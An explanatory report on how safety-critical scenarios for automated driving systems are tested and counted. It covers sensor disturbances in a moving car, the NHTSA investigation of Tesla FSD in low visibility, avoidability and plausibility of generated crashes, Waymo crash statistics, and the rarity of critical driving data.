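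The accuracy of the planned path is measured after perception, but it can also be a poor guide to safety because it doesn't account for traffic. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tested planners with corrupted sensor data. Two of them, UniAD and VAD, kept close to the expected path on average but performed poorly on collision measures. This is possible because an error of half a metre can be harmless on an empty road but may cause a crash beside a parked car.

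Such tests are still less common than tests of individual components. *Lost in Fog* (2026), which studies driving models that explain their decisions in language, says that existing work on robustness concentrates on perception and has not explored how natural sensor degradation affects a model's reasoning and leads to later failures.

### Disturbances in a real car

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the same disturbances on recorded data and in a moving car. They drove an adapted Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars, bends and no lane markings, while software altered the sensor readings as they arrived. One driving system steered with a neural network that took in camera images. The other detected objects with lidar and passed the results to a separate planner.

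They first measured the effect of 72 disturbances on a recording. They then took the disturbances that ran fast enough and tested them in the car, starting with the strongest version of each and moving to weaker ones only after a failure. The results on the recording did not predict the results in the car well, as four examples show.

| Disturbance | Effect on the recording | Result in the car |
|---|---|---|
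| Camera: high-pass filter | Very small steering error (0.10) | Collision near the end of the route at the highest strength |
| Camera: raindrops | Larger steering error (0.80) | Completed the route at the highest strength |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% of detections remained | Failed at all three strengths |
| Lidar: fewer points | 74% of detections remained | Completed the route at the highest strength |

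(The steering error is the mean squared difference from the network's output for the undisturbed images.)

A recording cannot show how steering errors build up. If the network steers slightly too far left on recorded images, the next image is still from the correct position. When the network is driving the car, the next image comes from further left, which may lead to another error. For lidar, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that brief gaps in detection caused the failures. Nearby vehicles were detected at least 94% of the time in successful drives, but in some runs the detections disappeared and reappeared between scans. A planner that receives such data may keep changing its path.

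The results again depended on how the software drew the weather. The car completed the route with one snow effect at its highest strength, but with another, which drew individual snowflakes, it could not start properly at four of the five strengths. Simulated sun glare made the car turn too little in bends at the three highest strengths, although sunlight was the mildest condition in Li and colleagues' detector tests.

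This is the most direct comparison among these studies, but it covers one car on one street at low speed. Lambertenghi and colleagues also appear to have driven with each disturbance at each strength only about once, so some individual results may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the mismatch between recorded and driven results appears for both driving systems and many disturbances.

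### Crashes in reduced visibility

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating whether similar errors contribute to crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. According to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the agency acted after a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The agency also had reports of three other crashes.

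After about a year and a half, NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this means the agency has found enough information to suggest a safety problem may be real and significant. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one.

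The crashes happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. FSD includes software that should recognise when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect "common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility", or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In further crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has updated the warning software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

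These cases closely fit Zhang and colleagues' analysis. Glare or dust was the triggering condition, the software did not correct the resulting error, and something was in the car's path. Only the driver could still prevent harm, and a late warning left little time to do so. FSD is a Level 2 system, so it is not an ADS. A Level 4 vehicle's software would have to handle the same loss of visibility without a driver.

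In the latest step reported, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, relays a report by Electrek and says Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. NHTSA asked for material related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". It also asked about a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. In July the agency had not decided whether to close the case or seek a recall.

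The investigation is good evidence that natural conditions can contribute to perception failures in crashes on real roads, but it cannot show how often this happens. NHTSA started from crashes, so its nine cases exclude drives in which FSD failed to detect something in glare but did not crash. The agency also suspects that the count is too low, because Tesla said limits in its data kept it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently.

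### The case for counting perception errors anyway

One reason to count harmless perception errors is that they can be found with little driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran 298 tests on a 128-second recording. Their whole study required more than 48 hours of real driving over several months, and the tests in the moving car covered only one street. A developer who changes a detector every week can rerun the tests on a recording after each change, but can hardly repeat the tests in a moving car that often.

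An error that is harmless in one traffic situation may be dangerous in another. If a detector loses a pedestrian for a second when she is 60 metres away, the car can still stop, but the developer has learned of a failure that matters when she is 30 metres away. Dismissing the error because the car could stop would repeat a weakness of the near-miss view, which can overlook failures that ended well by luck.

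Finding the errors can help even before anyone knows which ones are dangerous. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their steering network with disturbed images and then drove the car in real conditions such as rain, glare and dirt. They report that the retrained network handled these conditions better and still drove normally in good conditions.

The main objection is that developers may fix the wrong errors. If Lambertenghi and colleagues had tested only the disturbances with the largest effects on the recording, they would have missed the lidar noise that left 96% of detections intact but still made the car fail. A low error rate is therefore a poor reason to skip tests of the whole vehicle. Developers have good reason to run those tests when the error rate is high, but a high rate is weak grounds for calling a scenario safety-critical.

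Detector tests could come closer to measuring danger if they recorded how long each object remained undetected, how far away it was and whether it was in the car's path. Testers could then compare the longest detection gap with the maximum delay that would still let the car avoid a collision, such as the 0.67 seconds in the pedestrian example. They would still have to assume a speed, a braking rate and a traffic situation, and whether a gap is safe or fatal may depend on those assumptions.

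## Does a crash count if it is implausible or unavoidable?

Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on assumptions about speed, braking and response time. This matters most for dynamic cases, because software that rewards surrounding vehicles for causing collisions can produce crashes that no driver could prevent or that no real driver would cause. Some researchers think any crash is worth studying, since a car that can't avoid one may still be able to make it less severe. Others count a crash only if it is plausible and the car could have avoided it, because they think nothing can be learned about the system from other crashes.

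### A pedestrian 10 metres ahead

Suppose the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of the car instead of 30 and stops in its path. As before, the car is travelling at 50 km/h and needs 13.8 metres to stop, even if it brakes at once at 7 m/s². The time-to-collision is only 0.7 seconds, so the case is rated extremely critical on a near-miss measure. But it is excluded from tests of collision avoidance if the collision must be avoidable, because every ADS that relies on braking will hit her.

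In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) use "false rejection" for a failure in a test that the vehicle could not have passed. They also object to tests that a car can pass without reacting. For example, two cars approaching a merge at the same speed can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, they miss each other even if neither driver is paying attention. Neither kind of test measures how well the system drives, which is the best argument for excluding unavoidable crashes.

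But the car's speed when it hits the pedestrian also matters. It hits her at about 26 km/h if it brakes at once, about 44 km/h if it takes half a second to respond, and 50 km/h if it never detects her. A test that records only whether a collision occurred treats all three as the same failure. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi mention an earlier study that discarded unavoidable collisions as meaningless, but they think such collisions can still be relevant to testing.

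One compromise is to leave unavoidable crashes out of the collision rate and use them to measure impact speed. The two sides would still have to agree on which crashes are unavoidable, because a crash that braking can't prevent may still be avoidable in principle by swerving. In 0.7 seconds, a car that could immediately accelerate sideways at 7 m/s² would move about 1.8 metres, enough to miss a pedestrian in the middle of its path if the next lane were empty. No real car can reach that acceleration instantly, and a response time of half a second would leave almost no time to swerve.

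The crash looks unavoidable only if the scenario begins when the pedestrian steps out. If the car had already slowed to 30 km/h because of the low sun, it would stop in about 9 metres, including a half-second response.

### "Reasonably foreseeable and preventable"

In its framework, JAMA expects an ADS not to cause injuries in accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It uses measurements of real traffic, such as how close cars cut in and how fast they are going, to decide what is foreseeable. A crash is preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. Crashes that are foreseeable but not preventable are still relevant, because JAMA expects the system to reduce the harm.

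UN Regulation 157, which has covered the approval of automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, contains the same phrase and describes a competent driver in numbers. When another car cuts in, this driver behaves as follows:

1. The driver perceives a risk once the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins.
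4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

These figures can be used to calculate which cut-ins are preventable. If the other car is 25 km/h slower, the driver needs a gap of about 13 metres when they perceive the cut-in. If it is 40 km/h slower, they need about 24 metres. A cut-in at 20 metres is therefore preventable in the first case but not in the second.

The regulation applies this model to the movements of other vehicles. Applying it to the pedestrian is only an illustration, but it shows how much the choice of driver model matters. The table gives the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h under different assumptions. The third row uses the braking limit from a scenario generator described below.

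| Assumption | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Brakes at once at 7 m/s² | 13.8 m |
| Responds in 0.5 s, then brakes at 7 m/s² | 20.7 m |
| Brakes at once at 4 m/s² | 24.1 m |
| Competent driver with the regulation's figures | 32.7 m |

When the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the ADS in the second row stops with 9 metres to spare, while the competent driver hits her at about 23 km/h. If a regulator used this driver to define "preventable", an ADS could hit the pedestrian in a situation it should handle easily and still meet the standard. A model of a human driver sets a reasonable minimum for approval, but it is a poor guide to which failures a developer should investigate.

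### Feasibility limits in scenario generators

Some generators try to avoid producing impossible tests. *FREA* (2024) first uses existing data to estimate the largest set of situations in which the automated vehicle can still stay safe. It then trains the surrounding vehicles to be aggressive, using an objective that accounts for this set. The method aims to produce near misses in which the automated vehicle can still avoid a crash, though it can only be as reliable as its estimate of the set.

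In *AuthSim*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate a "danger distance" within which even immediate full braking can't prevent a crash. At this distance, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash equals the ego vehicle's maximum braking. They also define a boundary region just beyond it, where the ego vehicle can avoid a crash by braking hard after a short response time. Their software rewards the attacking vehicle more for entering the boundary region than for entering the region where a crash is inevitable.

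The AuthSim study compared its method with four others, generating 1,000 scenarios with each on a simulated three-lane motorway. It counted a collision as valid if the ego vehicle ran into another vehicle, and as invalid if another vehicle ran into the ego vehicle. Of AuthSim's 287 collisions, 270 (94.1%) were valid, compared with 60.4% to 76.6% for the other methods.

But the direction of impact is weak evidence of whether a crash was avoidable. If a car cuts in 2 metres ahead and brakes, the ego vehicle may have no chance to react before hitting it from behind. In AuthSim's valid lane-change collisions, the crash came on average only 0.75 seconds after the other car touched the lane marking, compared with 0.49 seconds for the method that rewarded a short time-to-collision. AuthSim's scenarios are less extreme, but a car that takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 4 m/s², as Yang and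 colleagues assume, can slow by only about 6 km/h in 0.75 seconds. Many of the "valid" collisions may still have been unavoidable by the time the other car reached the marking.

### Fault and avoidability

Another way to exclude uninformative crashes is to ask who caused them. Li, Sifakis and colleagues collected results from several test methods in which researchers had assigned responsibility for the crashes.

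| Test method | Crashes | Not attributed to the tested vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles start at random and keep a constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |

Other vehicles' mistakes cause most AV-Fuzzer crashes, which is strong evidence that unfiltered crash counts can mislead when used to judge an ADS. However, the share of such crashes varies too much to support a general correction.

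A driver can be at fault for a crash that someone else could have avoided. If a car runs a stop sign 60 metres ahead in full view, its driver is at fault, but a careful driver on the main road would brake. Li, Sifakis and colleagues limit their tests to conditions in which everyone else obeys the traffic rules, and say that a crash with a vehicle that unexpectedly runs a stop sign shouldn't count as a failure of the ADS. Under that rule, a system could see the offending car in time, do nothing, and not be counted as failing. The rule would also exclude much of what Li, Liu and colleagues call a dynamic case in their March 2025 proposal, since red-light running is one of its eight pre-crash situations. JAMA's criterion handles such crashes better, because a crash caused by another driver's offence can be both foreseeable and preventable.

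### Ordering scenarios by the safe options that remain

A yes-or-no test of avoidability doesn't distinguish between a crash that was easy to avoid and one that required perfect driving. Li, Sifakis and colleagues propose an order of criticality that does. For a given road layout and starting state of the car, let S(t) be the set of all safe ways to drive through test t. Test t is at least as critical as test u if

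S(t) ⊆ S(u),

which means that every safe way to drive through t would also be safe in u.

A pedestrian 30 metres ahead is a more critical case than one 60 metres ahead, because any braking that stops the car in time at 30 metres also works at 60, but gentle braking that works at 60 may fail at 30. At 10 metres, a car that can only brake has no safe option. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that testers can keep making a scenario more critical, by changing distances and speeds, until they reach the boundary between the hardest possible test and an impossible one.

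They calculate that boundary for simple junctions and merges where the car has to give way. One vehicle approaches on the main road at the speed limit, and another is stopped beyond the merge point. The car can wait if it has room to stop before the merge. It can go if it reaches the merge before the approaching vehicle and can then stop behind the stationary one. In an invented example, the car is 10 metres from the merge, travels at 5 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s². It reaches the merge after 1.5 seconds at about 8 m/s. To go safely, it needs a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h to be at least 21 metres from the merge and, if it brakes at 7 m/s², the stationary vehicle to be at least about 5 metres beyond it. If either vehicle is closer, the car is safe only if it waits.

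This measure is more principled than a short time-to-collision because it ranks a situation by what a driver could still do. But it can rank two tests only if all the safe options in one are also safe in the other. A test with a pedestrian on the left and one with a cyclist on the right may each rule out manoeuvres that the other allows, in which case neither is more critical. The measure also can't rank tests that leave the car no safe option. A braking car that can't avoid a pedestrian 10 metres ahead can't avoid one 5 metres ahead either, although it would hit the nearer one faster. So far, Li, Sifakis and colleagues have worked out the boundary only for scenarios with a single conflict.

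A system that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs, and five of them (Apollo and all four end-to-end programs) sometimes failed an easier test after passing a more critical one. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the types of scenario where it occurred. In another test, LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres away. When the researchers added a second car behind that one, 45 metres away, LMDrive waited, although the second car didn't affect whether merging was safe.

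Most of the failures occurred near the boundary. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight programs misjudged in 48% to 72% of tests whether they could go ahead. The boundary is therefore a good place to look for failures, but a team that tests only there will miss the inconsistent ones.

### Do generated crashes resemble real ones?

Plausibility needs its own evidence, because a crash can be avoidable without being plausible, or plausible without being avoidable. An example of the first is a crash with a car that reverses along a motorway in full view, and an example of the second is a crash with a child who runs out from behind a van 10 metres ahead.

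Song and colleagues at King's College London and Lund University compared simulated collisions with reports of real ones. They took 1,049 simulated crashes from DeepScenario, a dataset produced by software that searched for dangerous encounters for the Apollo driving program on a map of San Francisco. The real set contains 282 crashes that manufacturers reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, all with the vehicle in autonomous mode. The table gives some of the differences.

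| Share of crashes | Simulated | California reports |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 49.2% | 5.0% |
| In the dark with street lights | 49.6% | 32.6% |
| Rear-end collisions | 41.4% | 63.5% |
| Sideswipes | 34.6% | 17.4% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 10.1% | 0.4% (1 crash) |

The simulated set would give badly misleading estimates of how often automated cars crash in rain or hit pedestrians, but the figures do not show that the individual crashes are impossible. DeepScenario explored rain and sunshine equally, which largely explains why about half of its crashes happen in rain. The California figures also depend on where and when companies tested, which the reports don't state. If a company rarely tested in rain, its cars would have few crashes in rain even if they handled it badly.

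Song and colleagues also compared individual crashes by five attributes: weather, light, road surface, road condition and type of collision. The simulated set had 24 different combinations of these, 17 of which also appeared in the California reports. On average, the simulated combinations were closer to their nearest real neighbour than the real ones were to one another. Song and colleagues take this as a sign of similarity, but their method favours that result because they removed duplicates from each set. A simulated combination could therefore be identical to a real one, but no two real ones could be identical.

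Five broad attributes also can't show that a crash is plausible. The comparison included no speeds, distances or paths, so two rear-end collisions on dry roads in daylight would count as identical even if one followed an ordinary cut-in and the other a manoeuvre that no car could perform. DeepScenario's first author told Song and colleagues that the simulator could throw a vehicle into the air abnormally after a collision, and this comparison would not detect such faults.

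### Adding human driving habits

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, designed their generator to favour plausible behaviour. They first trained a model to imitate human drivers in two sets of recordings, NGSIM from an American motorway and INTERACTION from a busy junction. They then trained an attacking vehicle with one reward for approaching and hitting the tested vehicle and another for choosing actions similar to those of the imitation model.

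They ran 2,000 simulations and compared the results with those of an attacker that received only the first reward. The table shows the motorway results. The last row gives the full range of the attacking vehicle's acceleration, which was −3.1 to 2.1 m/s² in ordinary simulated driving.

| | Attack reward only | With human driving habits |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness score | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Attack score | 0.64 | 0.46 |
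| Collisions with the tested vehicle | 62.8% | 42.2% |
| Acceleration of the attacking vehicle | −6.7 to 10.6 m/s² | −4.9 to 6.3 m/s² |

The second method caused a third fewer collisions, which suggests that many crashes in the first depended on driving that people seldom do. The acceleration figures are the clearest evidence. A car that kept accelerating at the first method's 10.6 m/s² would reach 100 km/h in 2.6 seconds, which hardly any car on the road can do. At the second method's 6.3 m/s², it would take 4.4 seconds, so even the improved attacker sometimes accelerated as hard as a sports car at full throttle.

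The naturalness score is weaker evidence, because Hao and colleagues measured it with the same reward they used for training. An attacker trained to resemble their imitation model will score well on that measure. An independent test could check whether people can tell generated manoeuvres from recorded ones, or compare the generated manoeuvres with recordings the generator had never used.

Hao and colleagues use a weighted sum of naturalness and attack strength, and report an overall improvement of 44% on the motorway but only 1% at the junction. The junction result depends on the weights. The human-like attacker scored 0.77 for naturalness and 0.52 for attack strength there, while the attacker without human habits scored 0.56 and 0.90 and would have the higher total if the weights were equal. The tester has to choose how much danger to give up for realism, because the experiment doesn't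 determine the right weights.

They also report that all the collisions from their method were natural types, whereas the other method produced some "counter-intuitive" ones, including T-shaped collisions. Excluding these makes sense on a motorway, but at a junction it could remove a common danger, since 24 of the 282 California crashes were broadside collisions.

### Deliberate attacks

Deliberate attacks are the hardest case for any rule based on plausibility. A tester can use recordings to estimate how often cars cut in at 10 metres, because drivers will probably keep doing so at about the same rate, but not how often someone will stick a misleading patch on a stop sign. An attacker chooses the place, time and pattern to make the system fail, and may repeat a successful attack on every car with the same software. A million hours of ordinary traffic without an attack is therefore weak evidence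 that attacks are implausible.

Generators that imitate human driving are poorly suited to testing against attackers, because they penalise unusual behaviour even when an attacker would choose it. AuthSim likewise treats a deliberate side collision as having no practical significance for testing. Dismissing such collisions is reasonable when the aggressive vehicle is only used to find ordinary weaknesses, but not when the tester wants to know what a hostile driver could do.

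Testers can judge an attack's plausibility by the capability it requires instead of its frequency. They can ask what the attacker needs to know about the system, whether he needs physical access, how much the attack costs and whether it works at the relevant distances. By these criteria, a printed patch is plausible even if nobody has yet used one against a car. Changing individual pixels inside the car's computer is less plausible, unless the attacker has another way into the vehicle.

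Avoidability still applies to malicious attacks, but it depends on what a vehicle with sound perception could have done. If a patch hides a stop sign, the system can't respond to a sign it hasn't detected, but the failure is still avoidable if such a vehicle, or one with a stored map of the junction, could have stopped. If another driver deliberately rams the car from the side at close range, even perfect perception may not help, and the test can measure only how well the system limits the harm. Li, Sifakis and colleagues exclude malicious attacks from their tests, so their order of criticality does not address either case.

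### What would settle the dispute

Researchers who want to exclude unavoidable crashes should count a crash if someone can show that the car could have avoided it safely, within agreed limits on response time, braking and steering. *CriticalScenes* applies a similar rule, requiring that the original car could have braked or steered clear. Testers can check whether a crash was avoidable by replaying it with a reference driver. If the reference driver also crashes, the result is less conclusive, because a better driver might have avoided the crash.

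Those who want to include every crash argue that even unavoidable ones help improve a system. A developer could test this by training one copy of an ADS only on avoidable crashes and another, for the same amount of training, on a mix of avoidable and unavoidable ones, then comparing their collision rates and impact speeds in new scenarios. There would be a strong case for keeping unavoidable crashes in training if the mix lowered impact speeds without causing more collisions, and little reason to keep them otherwise. None of the studies described here ran this experiment.

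Both sides could also accept recordings of speeds, gaps and paths from real crashes and near misses as evidence of plausibility. If a generated manoeuvre falls within the recorded range, it's hard to call it implausible. If it falls outside, there may be too few recordings to tell. More data can improve the estimate of how often such an event happens, but regulators and the public still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and so how rare an event must be before an ADS no longer has to handle it.

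## Why safety-critical cases are hard to collect

Researchers have few recordings of real crashes and near misses, mainly because capturing one dangerous event requires recording a great deal of uneventful driving. More of these recordings could settle many of the disputes over which scenarios count as safety-critical.

### How many miles would show that a fleet is safe?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. For a fleet with the same rate, the probability of driving one mile without a death is

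R = 1 − 0.0000000109,

and the probability of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse, its developer needs a deathless record so long that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R), or about 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person dies along the way, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it rises to about 580 million.

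Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit, because precision depends on the number of deaths observed. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true rate requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Riedmaier and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 billion miles, but that is the distance needed to show that automated cars are safer than human drivers by a set factor.

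Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet could therefore show that it matches the human injury rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury, and could measure its own injury rate to within 20% in about 125 million miles.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take precautions when they build such a vehicle, so they have some evidence of its safety before test driving begins. The researcher would rather ask how much the driving adds to that evidence.

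An invented example shows how much earlier tests can matter. Suppose they justify an 80% probability that a fleet is ten times as safe as human drivers and a 20% probability that it is twice as dangerous. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability that the fleet is safer rises from 80% to 97%, although it has driven far fewer than 275 million miles. But this result depends heavily on the initial 80%, which a developer would have to defend with the kind of tests whose value is disputed.

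### What current robotaxi figures show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% reduction works out to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

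The table gives the crashes that caused any injury, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |
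| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

All these differences are statistically significant, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than average drivers on the same streets. Among crashes in which an airbag inflated, the difference is not yet significant for some types, including head-on crashes (9 against an expected 13) and secondary crashes (19 against an expected 30).

Independent research supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The rate for all these crashes was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the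 sample was small.

The figures don't support a similar conclusion about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would be only marginal evidence of a lower death rate. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately.

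It can also be unclear which deaths to count. Police in Dallas said a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The national rate includes all traffic deaths, regardless of fault. If a developer counts such a death against its fleet, the distance it needs to drive rises from 275 to 435 million miles.

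National deaths per mile are also a slightly unfair standard for a small fleet. If two human drivers collide and one person dies, the national rate includes the miles of both cars, but if a robotaxi and a human driver have the same crash, the fleet's rate counts the whole death and only the robotaxis' miles. Waymo avoids a similar problem in its own comparison by counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes or injured people.

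Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways, and the cities where it drives have little snow. Li and colleagues criticised such reports in 2025 as biased towards simple conditions. Waymo partly addresses this by weighting the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust them for the time of day. It also combines the results from all its software versions, so they don't show how safe the latest one is.

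Even this large record contains few cases of the software failing. Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews the company's accounts of 78 crashes that caused an injury or inflated an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the other four. Waymo wrote the accounts, so they may favour its cars. Even so, an engineer looking for driving errors would find only a handful of candidates in what was probably more than 100 million miles of driving.

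The mix of crashes can also be a misleading guide to choosing test scenarios. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a crash type whose rate falls by more than the total will make up a smaller share of crashes. Collisions from behind show the reverse effect, making up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers, even though Waymo has fewer of them per mile than expected from human drivers. A test set that copied Waymo's mix would contain few junction crashes, mostly because the cars already avoid them.

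### The curse of rarity

The rarity of dangerous events also makes it harder for software to learn from existing data. Liu and Feng (2022) describe this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Most recorded driving contains almost no information about rare failures, and its random variation can hide what little the rare events provide.

A neural network learns by small adjustments to its settings. Each recorded clip i suggests an adjustment, Xᵢ, and the training software uses the average of many:

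average adjustment = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n.

Liu and Feng divide the clips into critical and normal ones. They assume that the adjustments from normal clips average out to zero, so only the critical clips contribute anything useful for safety. But individual normal clips still shift the settings in one direction or another.

Suppose one training clip in a million is critical. Each critical clip changes one of the network's settings by +1, which is the right direction, while each normal clip changes it by +1 or −1 at random. In a million clips, the one critical clip contributes +1, but the random changes typically add up to about 1,000 in either direction. The network will learn almost nothing about the critical case, and a second training run on different clips may move the setting the opposite way. The critical clips' total matches the noise only at about a trillion clips, because it grows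 in proportion to the number of clips, while the noise grows in proportion to the square root of that number.

Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If critical events make up a share ρ of the data, then

variance using all clips ≥ (1 / ρ) × variance using only the critical clips,

where the variance measures how much the estimated adjustment would change from one sample to another. With ρ at one in a million, the estimate from all clips has at least a million times the variance.

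The proof assumes that normal clips are as noisy as critical ones. Liu and Feng consider this realistic early in training, when a network's settings are largely random. If normal clips produced no adjustment, removing them would change nothing. Both calculations also use the same recordings, so discarding normal clips removes noise but doesn't reduce the driving needed to collect the critical ones.

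Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may not be enough, because the software also has to learn from encounters in which the car avoided a crash. Most of a crash recording may also be uneventful until another vehicle does something dangerous, in which case the earlier part belongs with the normal data. Engineers who use Liu and Feng's remedy must therefore decide which moments are critical before training begins.

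### Searching recordings for rare cases

A company with millions of miles of recordings can search them automatically, but because safety-critical cases are rare, even an accurate search produces mostly false alarms. A realistic starting point for estimating the proportion of false alarms is the 0.03% of driving that Xu, Lin and colleagues kept for Waymo's long-tail dataset. That figure is a share of miles, but the calculation is easier with clips.

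Suppose a company has a million clips, of which 300 are critical, and a detector that flags 99% of the critical clips and ignores 99% of the others.

1. It flags 297 of the 300 critical clips.
2. It also flags 1% of the 999,700 ordinary clips, or 9,997.
3. Of the 10,294 clips it flags, 297 are critical, or about 2.9%.

If each clip lasts 20 seconds, people would have to watch about 57 hours of flagged video to find 297 critical clips. The detector would be intolerable as an alarm in a moving car, because the car would react to about 34 false dangers for every real one. For half of the flagged clips to be critical, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 3,400 ordinary clips.

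The software used by Xu, Lin and colleagues did much better than the hypothetical detector. Reviewers kept about 30% of the miles it selected, so it wrongly selected fewer than one in a thousand ordinary miles. But the paper doesn't report how many suitable events the software missed, since the reviewers checked only what it had selected. If it missed half, the true share of suitable driving would be about 0.06%.

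### Obstacles besides rarity

Engineers can't ask a pedestrian to step in front of a car to see whether it brakes, because the pedestrian could be hurt. On public roads, test cars have usually carried a trained operator who takes control when a failure seems imminent. The operator may prevent an injury, but the recording then doesn't show whether the car would have crashed. Developers work out afterward what the car would have done without the intervention, as Kalra and Paddock describe. A fleet's death rate on the road can't be estimated even to within 20% until 96 people have died.

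Recording ordinary drivers is safer, but *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) says that it can be prohibitively expensive or intrusive. The data also often contain only typical behaviour.

Labelling takes a lot of human time. Waymo's reviewers started with 6,888 miles that software had already selected, which at 25 miles per hour would be about 275 hours of driving. Combining existing datasets avoids some of this work but adds ordinary driving. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a team that merged 14 driving datasets, still had too few rare scenes, such as ones with police officers or geese, and then used Waymo's long-tail dataset to supply them.

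Even short written reports need careful labelling. IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicates from the federal crash data, then discarded about a quarter of the reported incidents, some because no real crash had occurred. They read the accounts of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would likely have reported only 22% of them to the police.

Companies also keep much of their data private. They must report crashes to the US government, but not the distance they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. According to Understanding AI, Tesla also redacts almost all the important information in its crash reports. Researchers can therefore study Waymo's crashes in some detail but can't tell whether other companies have the same problems.

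The records that become public usually lack the details needed to measure danger. Gamerdinger and colleagues rejected real accident datasets because these contain facts such as the time of day and the driver's age, but not the vehicles' speeds and dimensions. Without speeds and gaps, researchers cannot calculate a time-to-collision or determine whether the car could have stopped.

Crash reports can lack the measurements needed to reproduce a crash in a simulator. According to a federal report on a crash in Atlanta, copied in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a passenger car entered a junction at "a high rate of speed", hit an SUV and then struck a Waymo that had stopped for it. The account gives the order of events but no measured speeds or distances, and the street names are blank. An engineer would have to guess how fast the car was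 going and how much time the Waymo had.

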